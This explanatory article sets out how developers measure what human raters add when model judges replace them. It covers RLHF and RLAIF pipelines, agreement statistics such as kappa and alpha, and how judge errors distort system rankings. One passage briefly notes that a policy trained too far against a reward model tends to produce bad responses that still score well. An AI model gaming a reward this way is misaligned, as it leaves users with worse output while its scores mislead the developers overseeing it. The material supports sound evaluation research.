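# Replacing human raters with model judges to measure what human evaluation adds

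## What it means to measure the value of human judgement

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on people to say which outputs are good. A *human rater* scores an output or picks the better of two. Increasingly, developers prompt or train another language model, called a *model judge*, to do this instead. Model judges are faster and cheaper than human raters, so developers want to know what they lose by dropping the people and what they would gain by paying for more of them. One way to find out is to run the same process with and without the human verdicts and compare the results.

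Human judgement enters this work in three places. People supply the labels a model is trained on, score finished models so that a developer can decide which one to release, and check model judges by labelling a sample of the items a judge has already labelled. The value of a single human verdict can vary greatly between these uses. In training it is one label among thousands, while a few hundred labels that expose a faulty judge affect every verdict the judge gives afterwards.

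### From preference label to policy

Training labels go through the most steps before they affect anything a user sees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard process. It starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks one, which is recorded as a *preference label*. Developers collect choices because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

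A separate *reward model* then learns to give each response a numerical score that predicts the raters' choices. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. When the two scores are equal, the predicted split among raters is even. When they differ by 2, the higher-scoring response is predicted to get about 88 per cent of choices. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores.

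The last part is the *policy*, the model being trained. It writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a policy that moves too far tends to produce bad responses that score well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*) uses preference labels supplied by people. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (*RLAIF*) uses labels from a model judge instead, and the other steps can stay the same. Constitutional AI, an influential early example, replaced human labels on harmlessness with the verdicts of a model that compared two responses using a written list of principles, as *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) summarises it. Some methods skip the reward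 model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the policy directly on the labels, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train without preference labels, though Liu and colleagues note that such checks capture only a narrow part of quality.

Because this route is long, counting correct labels does not establish their value. A reward model can predict held-out human choices well and still produce a poor policy, since training pushes the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the data. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures a judge's accuracy separately from its usefulness for training. One measure is how often a judge gives every response in a group the same reward. The training algorithm in that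 work learns from differences within the group, so the policy learns nothing from identical rewards, even if they are accurate.

### Scoring finished models and checking the judge

In evaluation, labels determine the outcome directly, without a training step in between. In the common arena format, two models answer the same prompt, and a person or a model judge picks the better answer. The share of comparisons a model wins is its *win rate*. Human labels are valuable to the extent that they bring the estimated win rate, or the ranking based on it, closer to what a much larger panel of people would have given.

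Researchers can use a modest set of human labels to find a fault in a model judge, guide its repair and measure the disagreement that remains. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes a system that proposes improvements to user interfaces, with the language model GPT-5.4 judging the proposals. Human annotators also labelled proposals. The judge was lenient compared with their votes, with a false positive rate of 0.43. After the researchers added one sentence telling the judge to be conservative, its agreement with the human majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. By comparison, the experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.724.

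### Four quantities that share a name

V stands for some outcome, H for a set of human labels and A for a set of model labels. "The value of human labels" can mean at least four different things.

In an invented example, a developer holds 1,000 human labels and 20,000 labels from a model judge. V is the trained policy's win rate against the starting model, with fresh human raters choosing the winner. With no labels, the policy is the starting model, so V is 50 per cent. V rises to 64 per cent after training on the human labels alone, 66 per cent on the model labels alone, and 69 per cent on both. Adding another 100 human labels to both sets raises V to 69.2 per cent.

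| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from human labels alone | V(H) − V(nothing) | 64 − 50 = 14 points |
| Swap difference | V(H) − V(A) | 64 − 66 = −2 points |
| Gain from adding human labels | V(A and H) − V(A) | 69 − 66 = 3 points |
| Gain from the next hundred | V(A and H and 100 more) − V(A and H) | 69.2 − 69 = 0.2 points |

Each figure is relevant to a different decision. The 14 points matter to a developer with no other source of labels, and the −2 to one choosing between paying raters and running a judge. The 3 points matter to a developer who will run the judge in any case, and the 0.2 to one deciding whether to extend the raters' contract. The common mistake is to use one figure in place of another, usually by concluding that the raters add nothing because the judge does at least as well as they do. In the example, the judge does better than the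 raters, but adding their labels to the judge's still gains 3 points.

Human labels alone add 14 points and model labels alone add 16, but together they add 19 rather than 30 because much of the information in the two sets overlaps. The credit for human labels therefore depends on which set is added first, and the Shapley value averages that credit over both orders.

Experiments differ in which of these quantities they can estimate. A *substitution experiment* replaces human labels with model labels, holds the rest fixed, and estimates the swap difference. An *ablation* removes one source without replacing it. Removing the human labels lowers performance by 14 points if they were the only labels and by 3 if the model labels stay, so an ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing which labels remained. An *addition* experiment adds human labels to the model labels. It should gain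 the same 3 points that the second ablation lost, provided that the developer has not tuned the training settings for one mixture and then reused them for the other.

"Holds the rest fixed" also leaves open whether the number of labels should be held fixed. Suppose that 1,000 model labels, the same number as the human ones, would have given a win rate of only 60 per cent. The swap difference would then be +4 points, compared with −2 when 20,000 model labels were used. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses equal numbers. The researchers labelled one pool of response pairs three ways: with a judge's stated verdicts, with a probe fitted to human labels that reads the judge's preference from inside the model, and with reference labels. They trained a small policy on each set of labels and tested all three policies on held-out reference labels. This design isolates the quality of the labels, but it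 doesn't account for the judge's lower cost, which is usually the reason for using one.

### An early experiment with robots and video games

The question predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long, using the same Bradley–Terry step to learn a reward. They replaced the human rater with a synthetic oracle rather than a model judge. The oracle was a program that looked up the task's true reward and always chose the clip that had earned more of it.

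On eight simulated robotics tasks, the researchers compared 700 human queries with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. But on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better. The instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was more useful than the small bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

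The Atari results, with 5,500 human queries per game, varied more. Policies trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often matched those trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the resulting policy beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score.

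These figures are rough. The human arm was a single run on each task, while the synthetic curves averaged five runs in robotics and three in Atari. Training on learned rewards is also less stable than training on true ones, according to the paper, so some of the gap between "half as efficient" and "equally efficient" may be luck. One of the researchers labelled two of the robotics tasks, so not all the raters were outsiders. The experiment also estimates only a swap difference, and it favours the substitute because the same function produced the synthetic labels and scored the results. Human labels still did better on Ant, which is probably the most interesting result in the comparison.

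Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, all with synthetic labels. In one, they collected all the labels at the start of training, and performance was poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. A label's value can depend on when the rater gives it, because early labels describe behaviour that the policy soon stops producing.

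### What moves the answer

A general-purpose judge is better prepared for some tasks than for others. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects human preferences about where advertisements should appear in a chatbot's answers. An 8-billion-parameter model was the weakest judge in the comparison before training, but after training on these preferences it scored significantly above the range of the strongest general models. Those models were only prompted, so part of the gain may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the human labels. Still, the labels evidently contained information that prompting had not brought out.

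The effect of the judge's quality is easier to calculate. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses $n$ human labels to correct a larger set of model labels, and bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. One term of the bound grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, so halving the disagreement reduces that term as much as doubling the number of human labels. The disagreement rate can also vary with the prompts. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites earlier work in which judges of harmfulness fell close to chance on red-teaming prompts, which are deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. According to *ABC-Align* (2026), a labelling model's error is a persistent bias that extra model labels do not average away.

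V(A and H) also depends on how the developer combines the two sets. In a test on film reviews, Xia and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. Training on the plain mixture gave a win rate of 83.92 per cent against the starting model. Using the restored labels to estimate and subtract the judge's error gave 93.30 per cent, close to the 96.14 per cent from training on true labels alone. The gap may be a different size with real judges and human raters, because random errors are easier to handle than a real judge's consistent biases, and the "human" labels in this test came from a language model.

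Whether replacing preference labels improves a policy can depend on the training algorithm. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced 50,000 original preference labels with labels from a probe on a model's internal activations. Under identity preference optimisation, human raters preferred the probe-trained policy in 76.2 per cent of comparisons. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the probe-trained policy did worse than the policy trained on the original labels.

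Each additional hundred labels adds less value as the dataset grows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, the hundred comparisons after the first 1,000 add about 11 times as much as the hundred after the first 10,000, and about 120 times as much as the hundred after the first 100,000. The exact shape is uncertain because a plain logarithm fits almost as well, but a straight line fits badly. The preferences came from a large reward model instead of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

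The measured value of human judgement also depends on the metric and on the model used to measure it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human preference data with a growing share of the labels swapped. Swapping about 16 per cent of the labels halved the score gap between preferred and rejected responses in a small model, while a larger model required about 33 per cent. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred response did not fall at the same rate, so the same swapped labels look more or less harmful depending on the metric.

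Many experiments don't use people to measure the outcome. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one model, gpt-oss-120b, both to label the training data for its judges and to score the final policies. This keeps the comparison between judges clean, but the outcome is then closeness to gpt-oss-120b, and any human label that differed from the model's would count as an error. If the hypothetical developer above had also used the judge that produced the 20,000 labels to pick the winners, the swap difference would probably have been well below −2 points. Measuring the outcome with human raters avoids that problem, but the result may then depend on which people are asked. Liu and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 participants in 75 countries whose designers recorded who gave each rating because preferences differ between groups. Two panels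 drawn from it could assign the same policy different values of V.

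## How agreement between model judges and people is scored

Substitution experiments are expensive, so most developers who want to replace human raters start with a cheaper check, counting how often the judge's verdicts match people's on the same items. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer relies on the judge alone once its agreement with a convenience sample of expert ratings passes some threshold. Agreement is the usual argument for dropping human raters, but it isn't one of the four quantities defined above, because matching people's verdicts does not in itself improve any outcome. The same judge can also get very different agreement figures depending on how researchers compute them.

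### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with matching verdicts}}{\text{all items}}$$

Raters who guess at random still match some of the time. With two equally likely verdicts they match on half the items, and with three on a third. They match more often if both of them favour the same verdict. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, using how often each rater gives each verdict:

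$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of items to which the first and second raters give verdict $k$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs of responses, A and B, and agree on 80 of them.

| | Both verdicts equally common | Both raters choose A 90% of the time |
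| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose A | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose B | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the right-hand column, each rater chooses B ten times, but never on the same item as the other. Two people who chose A 90 per cent of the time without reading the responses would be expected to agree slightly more often than these raters do.

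*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, even if the number varies from item to item, and on an ordered scale it can treat ratings of 1 and 4 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. To calculate it, researchers measure how much the raters actually disagree, $D_o$, and work out how much they would disagree if someone pooled all the verdicts and reassigned them at random, $D_e$. Alpha is then $1 - D_o/D_e$. For the two columns above, it gives 0.60 and −0.11, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

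The right correction for chance is debatable. Randolph's kappa assumes that chance produces every verdict equally often, so it gives 0.6 for both columns. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of correction matters with real verdicts. It examines 26 comparisons between the chatbots Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 on which the human raters were unanimous. GPT-4 matched the human verdict in 85 per cent of them, which gave an alpha of −0.05 and a Randolph's kappa of 0.77. Alpha was so low because the verdicts varied very little, with people preferring GPT-3.5 in 92 per cent of the comparisons.

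Elangovan and colleagues think Randolph's version fits better when the aim is to find the better of two models and one wins almost every time. That seems reasonable for picking a winner, but a high score is weak evidence that the judge can tell individual responses apart. Claude 3 Sonnet, a second judge in the same test, chose GPT-3.5 in all 26 comparisons and so matched people 92 per cent of the time.

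### When the verdicts are scores

If raters give scores instead of picking a winner, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's applies the same idea to ranks. Neither changes if the judge adds a point to every score. Suppose people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although the two never give the same score. One version of the *intraclass correlation* measures absolute agreement by counting this offset as error, and it is 0.77 here. The offset matters if a developer reports an average score, but not if they only want to rank answers.

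Whether a judge looks acceptable can depend on the measure. Elangovan and colleagues used SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries that three experts each scored from 1 to 5. On relevance, the GPT-4-based scoring method G-Eval had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the median expert score, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Alpha on the same ratings was 0.25, low enough to reject the judge. Rank correlations are also awkward on a five-point scale because so many items share a rank.

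### Where "over 80 per cent" comes from

The best-known agreement figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, with ties allowed. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If its preference flipped, the researchers recorded a tie.

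| Verdicts compared | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The paper's main claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80 per cent of the time and so matches the level of agreement between humans, relies on the right-hand column. For the first question, that column leaves out 36 per cent of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person because at least one of them recorded a tie. The published counts imply that the two agreed on only about a third of the omitted cases. Leaving these cases out is defensible if a tie means that the answers are equally good and the verdict doesn't matter, but harder to defend when the tie came from contradictory verdicts by GPT-4.

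Dropping ties can also make a weaker judge look closer to a stronger one. Zheng and colleagues ran the same comparison on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. With ties dropped, Claude-v1 matched 84 per cent of the remaining votes and GPT-4 matched 87 per cent. But those figures cover only 48 per cent of Claude-v1's comparisons and 63 per cent of GPT-4's. With ties counted, agreement was 53 per cent for Claude-v1 and 64 per cent for GPT-4.

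Some of the human votes were also open to change. When a rater on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34 per cent.

### Other choices that move the figure

To test how much the order of responses affects a model judge's verdict, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 per cent and Claude-v1 in 24 per cent. The test was deliberately hard because the answers were so similar. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8 per cent of cases.

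Showing the judge each pair once, in random order, keeps unstable verdicts in the data. If the judge is following position, those verdicts match a person's choice about half the time. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, turns them into ties, which the researcher can count or drop. Consistency is also a poor guide to agreement. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency to 77.5 per cent but left its agreement with people about the same.

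On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for the most unequal pairs, excluding ties. The same judge and raters will therefore agree more often on a test set that includes a very weak model than on one made up of closely matched models.

**Keeping only clear cases.** Elangovan and colleagues also used MNLI, a dataset in which five people each labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across all 10,000 items, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model looked as reliable as a person. The model's alpha with the majority rose to 0.83 on the 58 per cent of items where all five people agreed. It fell to 0.37 on the 16 per cent with the most disagreement, where alpha among the people was 0.04.

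Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the apparent parity comes largely from the disputed items. Even a random labeller can look good on those, because when two people disagree on a two-way choice, any label matches one of them. But the unanimous items probably overstate the gap. Alpha among the five people is 1.00 on these items only because the researchers selected items on which all five agreed, and a sixth person would presumably have disagreed on some.

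Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer response A. Two people picked at random agree 82 per cent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), while a judge that chooses A agrees with a random person 90 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, just by siding with the majority. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues also compared each person with the human majority. With ties dropped, people agreed with the majority 90 per cent of the time on the first question, and the paper treats this as the upper limit for GPT-4's agreement, which was 85 per cent.

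Comparing the judge with the majority instead of one person can also change the judge's own score. Elangovan and colleagues examined 36 MT-Bench comparisons between Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, each with at least three human votes. GPT-4 matched a single rater in 56 per cent of them and the majority in 69 per cent. In the full MT-Bench data, the switch raised agreement on the first question only from 66 to 67 per cent with ties counted, probably because the majorities were so small. The counts give an average of about 1.6 votes per comparison, so more than a third of the "majorities" must have been one person.

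In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks. Each scored every item on three scales, with fractions allowed. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. For individual models on the 0–5 scale, the correlation ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

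The type of item affected the correlation much more than the scale did. On the MT-Bench items the correlation was between 0.470 and 0.570, and the 0–10 scale had the highest correlation instead of the lowest. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so that reversal may be due to chance. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between people's and models' scores was smaller for MT-Bench (8.5 per cent of the scale) than for a sentence-similarity benchmark (10.2 per cent), even though the correlation for the latter was 0.905. An intraclass correlation compares disagreement with the spread between items, so it drops when all the answers are of similar quality, much as kappa drops when one verdict dominates.

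### Agreement with specialists

Matching the judgments of graduate students on general chatbot answers is a fairly easy test for a model judge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists instead for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Each group compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 instructions in its own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68 per cent of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 64 and 72 per cent.

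The 68 per cent is not directly comparable with either MT-Bench column. The survey asked which response was better overall, apparently without offering a tie, so close calls stayed in the data and chance agreement was at least 50 per cent. If both verdicts were equally common, 68 per cent would be a kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the dietitians among themselves. The shortfall of 7 or 8 points against other specialists is the more informative comparison.

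The 68 and 64 per cent also come from a prompt that told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field. Without the expert role, the figures were 64 and 60 per cent. One instruction out of 25 is 4 per cent, so the expert prompt may have changed the result on just one instruction in each field.

The written explanations are probably better evidence of where the judge and the specialists differed. GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, whereas specialists wanted an answer a client could absorb. It also failed to flag some advice that specialists considered inaccurate or harmful.

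Agreement can vary just as much within a single subject. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by models, experts and crowdworkers of how well people express empathy in text conversations. Kim reports that agreement between models and experts in that study, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. An average would hide both the dimensions a developer could leave to a model and those where the model's ratings are close to useless as a substitute for an expert's.

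According to the study's 2025 preprint, the experts also varied in how much they agreed with each other, agreeing most on clear, observable behaviours and less on more subjective qualities. Models were generally reliable in the same contexts as the experts. Where experts agreed substantially, the models matched them better than crowdworkers did, so replacing crowdworkers with a model could bring the labels closer to expert opinion.

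Most of these figures come from judges that developers have since replaced, and they may not hold for other models. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the early GPT-4 results do not directly show whether smaller, locally run models are as reliable. Newer models do not always score high. The repaired GPT-5.4 judge of interface improvements had a kappa of 0.48, which would mean matching the human majority on 74 per cent of items if both verdicts were equally common.

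## What an agreement rate of 70 to 85 per cent does and does not show

Many of the agreement rates that researchers report for two-way choices lie between 70 and 85 per cent. Developers who want to drop their human raters often build on such a rate with an argument like this:

1. The model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.
2. Raters who agree that often are interchangeable.
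3. A rater adds nothing when an interchangeable one is already doing the work, so the human raters add nothing.

### Are the two rates comparable?

The argument starts by comparing two agreement rates, which is only fair if both come from the same kind of items. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared training on human labels with training on labels from Google's PaLM 2 models, and found the resulting summarisation policies about equally good. The largest PaLM 2 model picked the same summary of a Reddit post as the human rater 78.0 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues considered this good because the published agreement rate among people for that dataset was 73 to 77 per cent.

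But the two figures cover different pairs of summaries. Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human rater was very confident, scoring 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. The human figure comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the dataset. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time and with the hired raters 77 per cent. These rates exclude cases where someone had no preference but include choices made with little confidence. Both summaries in each pair also came from the same small model, so they were probably close in quality.

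People agree more often on the choices they are sure about. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each rater, above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80 per cent of the time. The thresholds varied between raters, so 80 per cent isn't exactly the human agreement rate for Lee and colleagues' pairs, but it is probably a better estimate than 73 to 77 per cent. PaLM 2's 78.0 per cent is then slightly below human agreement rather than slightly above it. That figure was also the best result from eleven prompts, although with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, choosing the best prompt can't have raised it by much.

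The human agreement rate varies by far more than the gap in question. Stiennon's raters agreed with researchers about 65 per cent of the time for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, and about 85 per cent for the best raters on the easiest pairs. A judge with 78 per cent agreement could therefore look better or worse than people, depending on which pairs the human figure came from.

### From agreement to accuracy

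Even if a fair comparison finds that the rates match, the model and the human rater may not be interchangeable. That depends on how often each is right, which agreement measures only indirectly because the human is sometimes wrong too.

Assume that every pair has one correct verdict, such as the one a large and careful panel would settle on. Each person gives it with probability $h$, and people's errors are independent of each other. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 75 per cent of the time, then

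$$h^2 + (1-h)^2 = 0.75$$

This rearranges to $(2h-1)^2 = 0.5$, so $h = (1+\sqrt{0.5})/2$, or about 85.4 per cent. A judge that is right with probability $j$, and whose errors are also independent, agrees with one person at the rate

$$A = hj + (1-h)(1-j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{2A-1}{2h-1}\right)$$

A perfect judge has $j = 1$, which gives $A = h$. It would agree with a single person only 85.4 per cent of the time, because the person is wrong on the other 14.6 per cent. At 78 per cent agreement, $2A-1$ is 0.56 and $2h-1$ is 0.707, so the judge is right about 90 per cent of the time.

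If the judge's errors are not independent of the person's, the agreement rate gives only a range for the judge's accuracy. Suppose that on 100 pairs the person makes 14.6 errors and the judge disagrees with the person 22 times. There are only two possible verdicts, so whenever the two disagree, one of them is right. In the best case for the judge, its disagreements include all 14.6 of the person's errors. It is right on those and wrong on the remaining 7.4, for an accuracy of about 93 per cent. In the worst case, it repeats all of the person's errors and is also wrong on all 22 disagreements, which makes 36.6 errors and an accuracy of about 63 per cent. In general, the judge's accuracy can be up to 14.6 points above or below its agreement rate.

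| Agreement with one person | Judge's accuracy if errors are independent | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 78% | 55% | 85% |
| 78% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| 85% | 99.5% | 70% | 99.6% |

If errors are independent, the argument for interchangeability is fairly strong. When people agree with each other 75 per cent of the time, a judge that agrees with them at the same rate is exactly as accurate as a person, and one at 78 per cent is more accurate. But the result is sensitive to the human rate. If people agree on 80 per cent of Lee and colleagues' high-confidence pairs, each person is right 88.7 per cent of the time. PaLM 2, at 78 per cent agreement, would then be right about 86 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a person.

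Independence is also a strong assumption, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose that everyone gets the easy half of the pairs right and guesses on the hard half. Two people still agree 75 per cent of the time, but each is now right only 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge would agree with a person on 75 per cent of the pairs, and so would a judge that got the easy half right and guessed on the rest. The agreement rate can't distinguish the two judges in this case.

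A judge may also have learned the raters' mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those evaluations. Such a judge would agree with raters partly because it makes the same mistakes, so its accuracy would be nearer the bottom of the range that its agreement rate allows.

People and models could share a preference for longer answers. On one small set of pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' study, a rule based only on length matched the combined verdict of several raters 80 per cent of the time, while a single rater matched it 66 per cent of the time. The standard errors were about 9 and 8 points, so the rule may not have done better than a person. But a word count is not interchangeable with a human rater, even though its agreement rate here was just as high.

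### Rankings of whole systems

Developers often care less about single verdicts than about which of several systems is best. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge's mistakes do not necessarily cancel out, even over thousands of items.

Judge bias is the difference between the average scores that the judge and the human standard give a system. Suppose each output either passes or fails, and the judge agrees with the human standard at rate $r$, so it is wrong on a share $1-r$ of the outputs. Every wrong pass raises the system's average and every wrong fail lowers it. If the errors are evenly split, they cancel. The bias is $1-r$ if they are all wrong passes and $-(1-r)$ if they are all wrong fails. The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, and testing more outputs doesn't reduce the bias.

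Suppose human raters would pass 50 per cent of system A's outputs and 60 per cent of system B's, and a model judge agrees with them on 85 per cent of the outputs from each. If all the judge's errors favour A and count against B, it passes 65 per cent of A's outputs and 45 per cent of B's. With an agreement rate of $r$, a developer relying on agreement alone can be sure of the order only if the true gap is more than $2(1-r)$, which is 30 points here. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above 99 per cent for every system tested.

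That is a worst case. A bias that is equal for all systems leaves the ranking unchanged, and most judges probably make errors in both directions. But Dorner and colleagues also found badly wrong rankings when they replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, with a judge's own answers. In one test, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, judged the ten models that then led a public leaderboard, and the resulting order was far from the true one. In a second, partly artificial test, GPT-4, with 84 per cent accuracy, judged Claude Sonnet and two invented versions of it. The researchers had made these versions 5 and 10 points better by correcting some of Sonnet's wrong answers. GPT-4's labels also put the models in the wrong order.

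A judge can agree with the true marks on 80 per cent of each system's answers and still rank the worse system higher. Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. System X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, for a true score of 85, and system Y gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, for a true score of 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it gives a point to a system that makes the same mistake and no point to one that answers correctly. X makes the same mistake 15 times and Y 5 times, so the judge gives X 95 and Y 85. For both systems, its marks are wrong on those 20 questions and right on the other 80.

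Using a judge's own answers as the key is a harsh test, because a judge can often identify a good answer that it could not produce. The problem is most likely with new systems that are better than the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns of a similar problem when a judge is more reliable on some parts of the test set than on others. Its method estimates a system's score from the judge's true and false positive rates, which a single agreement rate combines.

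### What an interchangeable rater still adds

People can still add accuracy when the judge is exactly as good as a person. Under the independence assumption, if a judge and two people are each right 85.4 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 94.2 per cent of the time. Adding the two people cuts the error rate by more than half, from 14.6 to 5.8 per cent.

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three human raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Agreement should have risen to about 78 per cent if everyone's errors were independent, and stayed at 72 if everyone had been right on the easy pairs and guessed on the rest. Independence therefore seems a reasonable approximation for these raters, although the comparison would not reveal mistakes that the raters and researchers all shared.

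How much people add to a model judge depends on how far its errors overlap with theirs. A judge that reproduced a person's verdicts, including the mistakes, would make that person's labels redundant, but its agreement rate would be close to 100 per cent. At 78 per cent, the person and the judge differ on 22 items in every 100. Those differences could be corrections of the judge's errors or noise in the person's labels, and the agreement rate would be the same either way.

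### Questions the judge cannot answer

An overall agreement rate can hide a group of questions on which the judge is close to useless. If a judge agreed with people 90 per cent of the time on the four-fifths of questions it can answer and 50 per cent of the time on the rest, its overall rate would be 82 per cent, but it would be guessing on the questions where a developer most needs help.

According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, *No Free Labels* (2025) found that model judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. The study includes 1,200 responses that people labelled for correctness and a finance benchmark with questions such as how different accounting methods treat one company's stake in another.

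*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on a Polish legal qualifying exam. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90 per cent. When another model graded the answers, its assessments differed substantially from the human examiners'. The grading model plausibly lacked legal knowledge, but it may also have applied the marking criteria differently.

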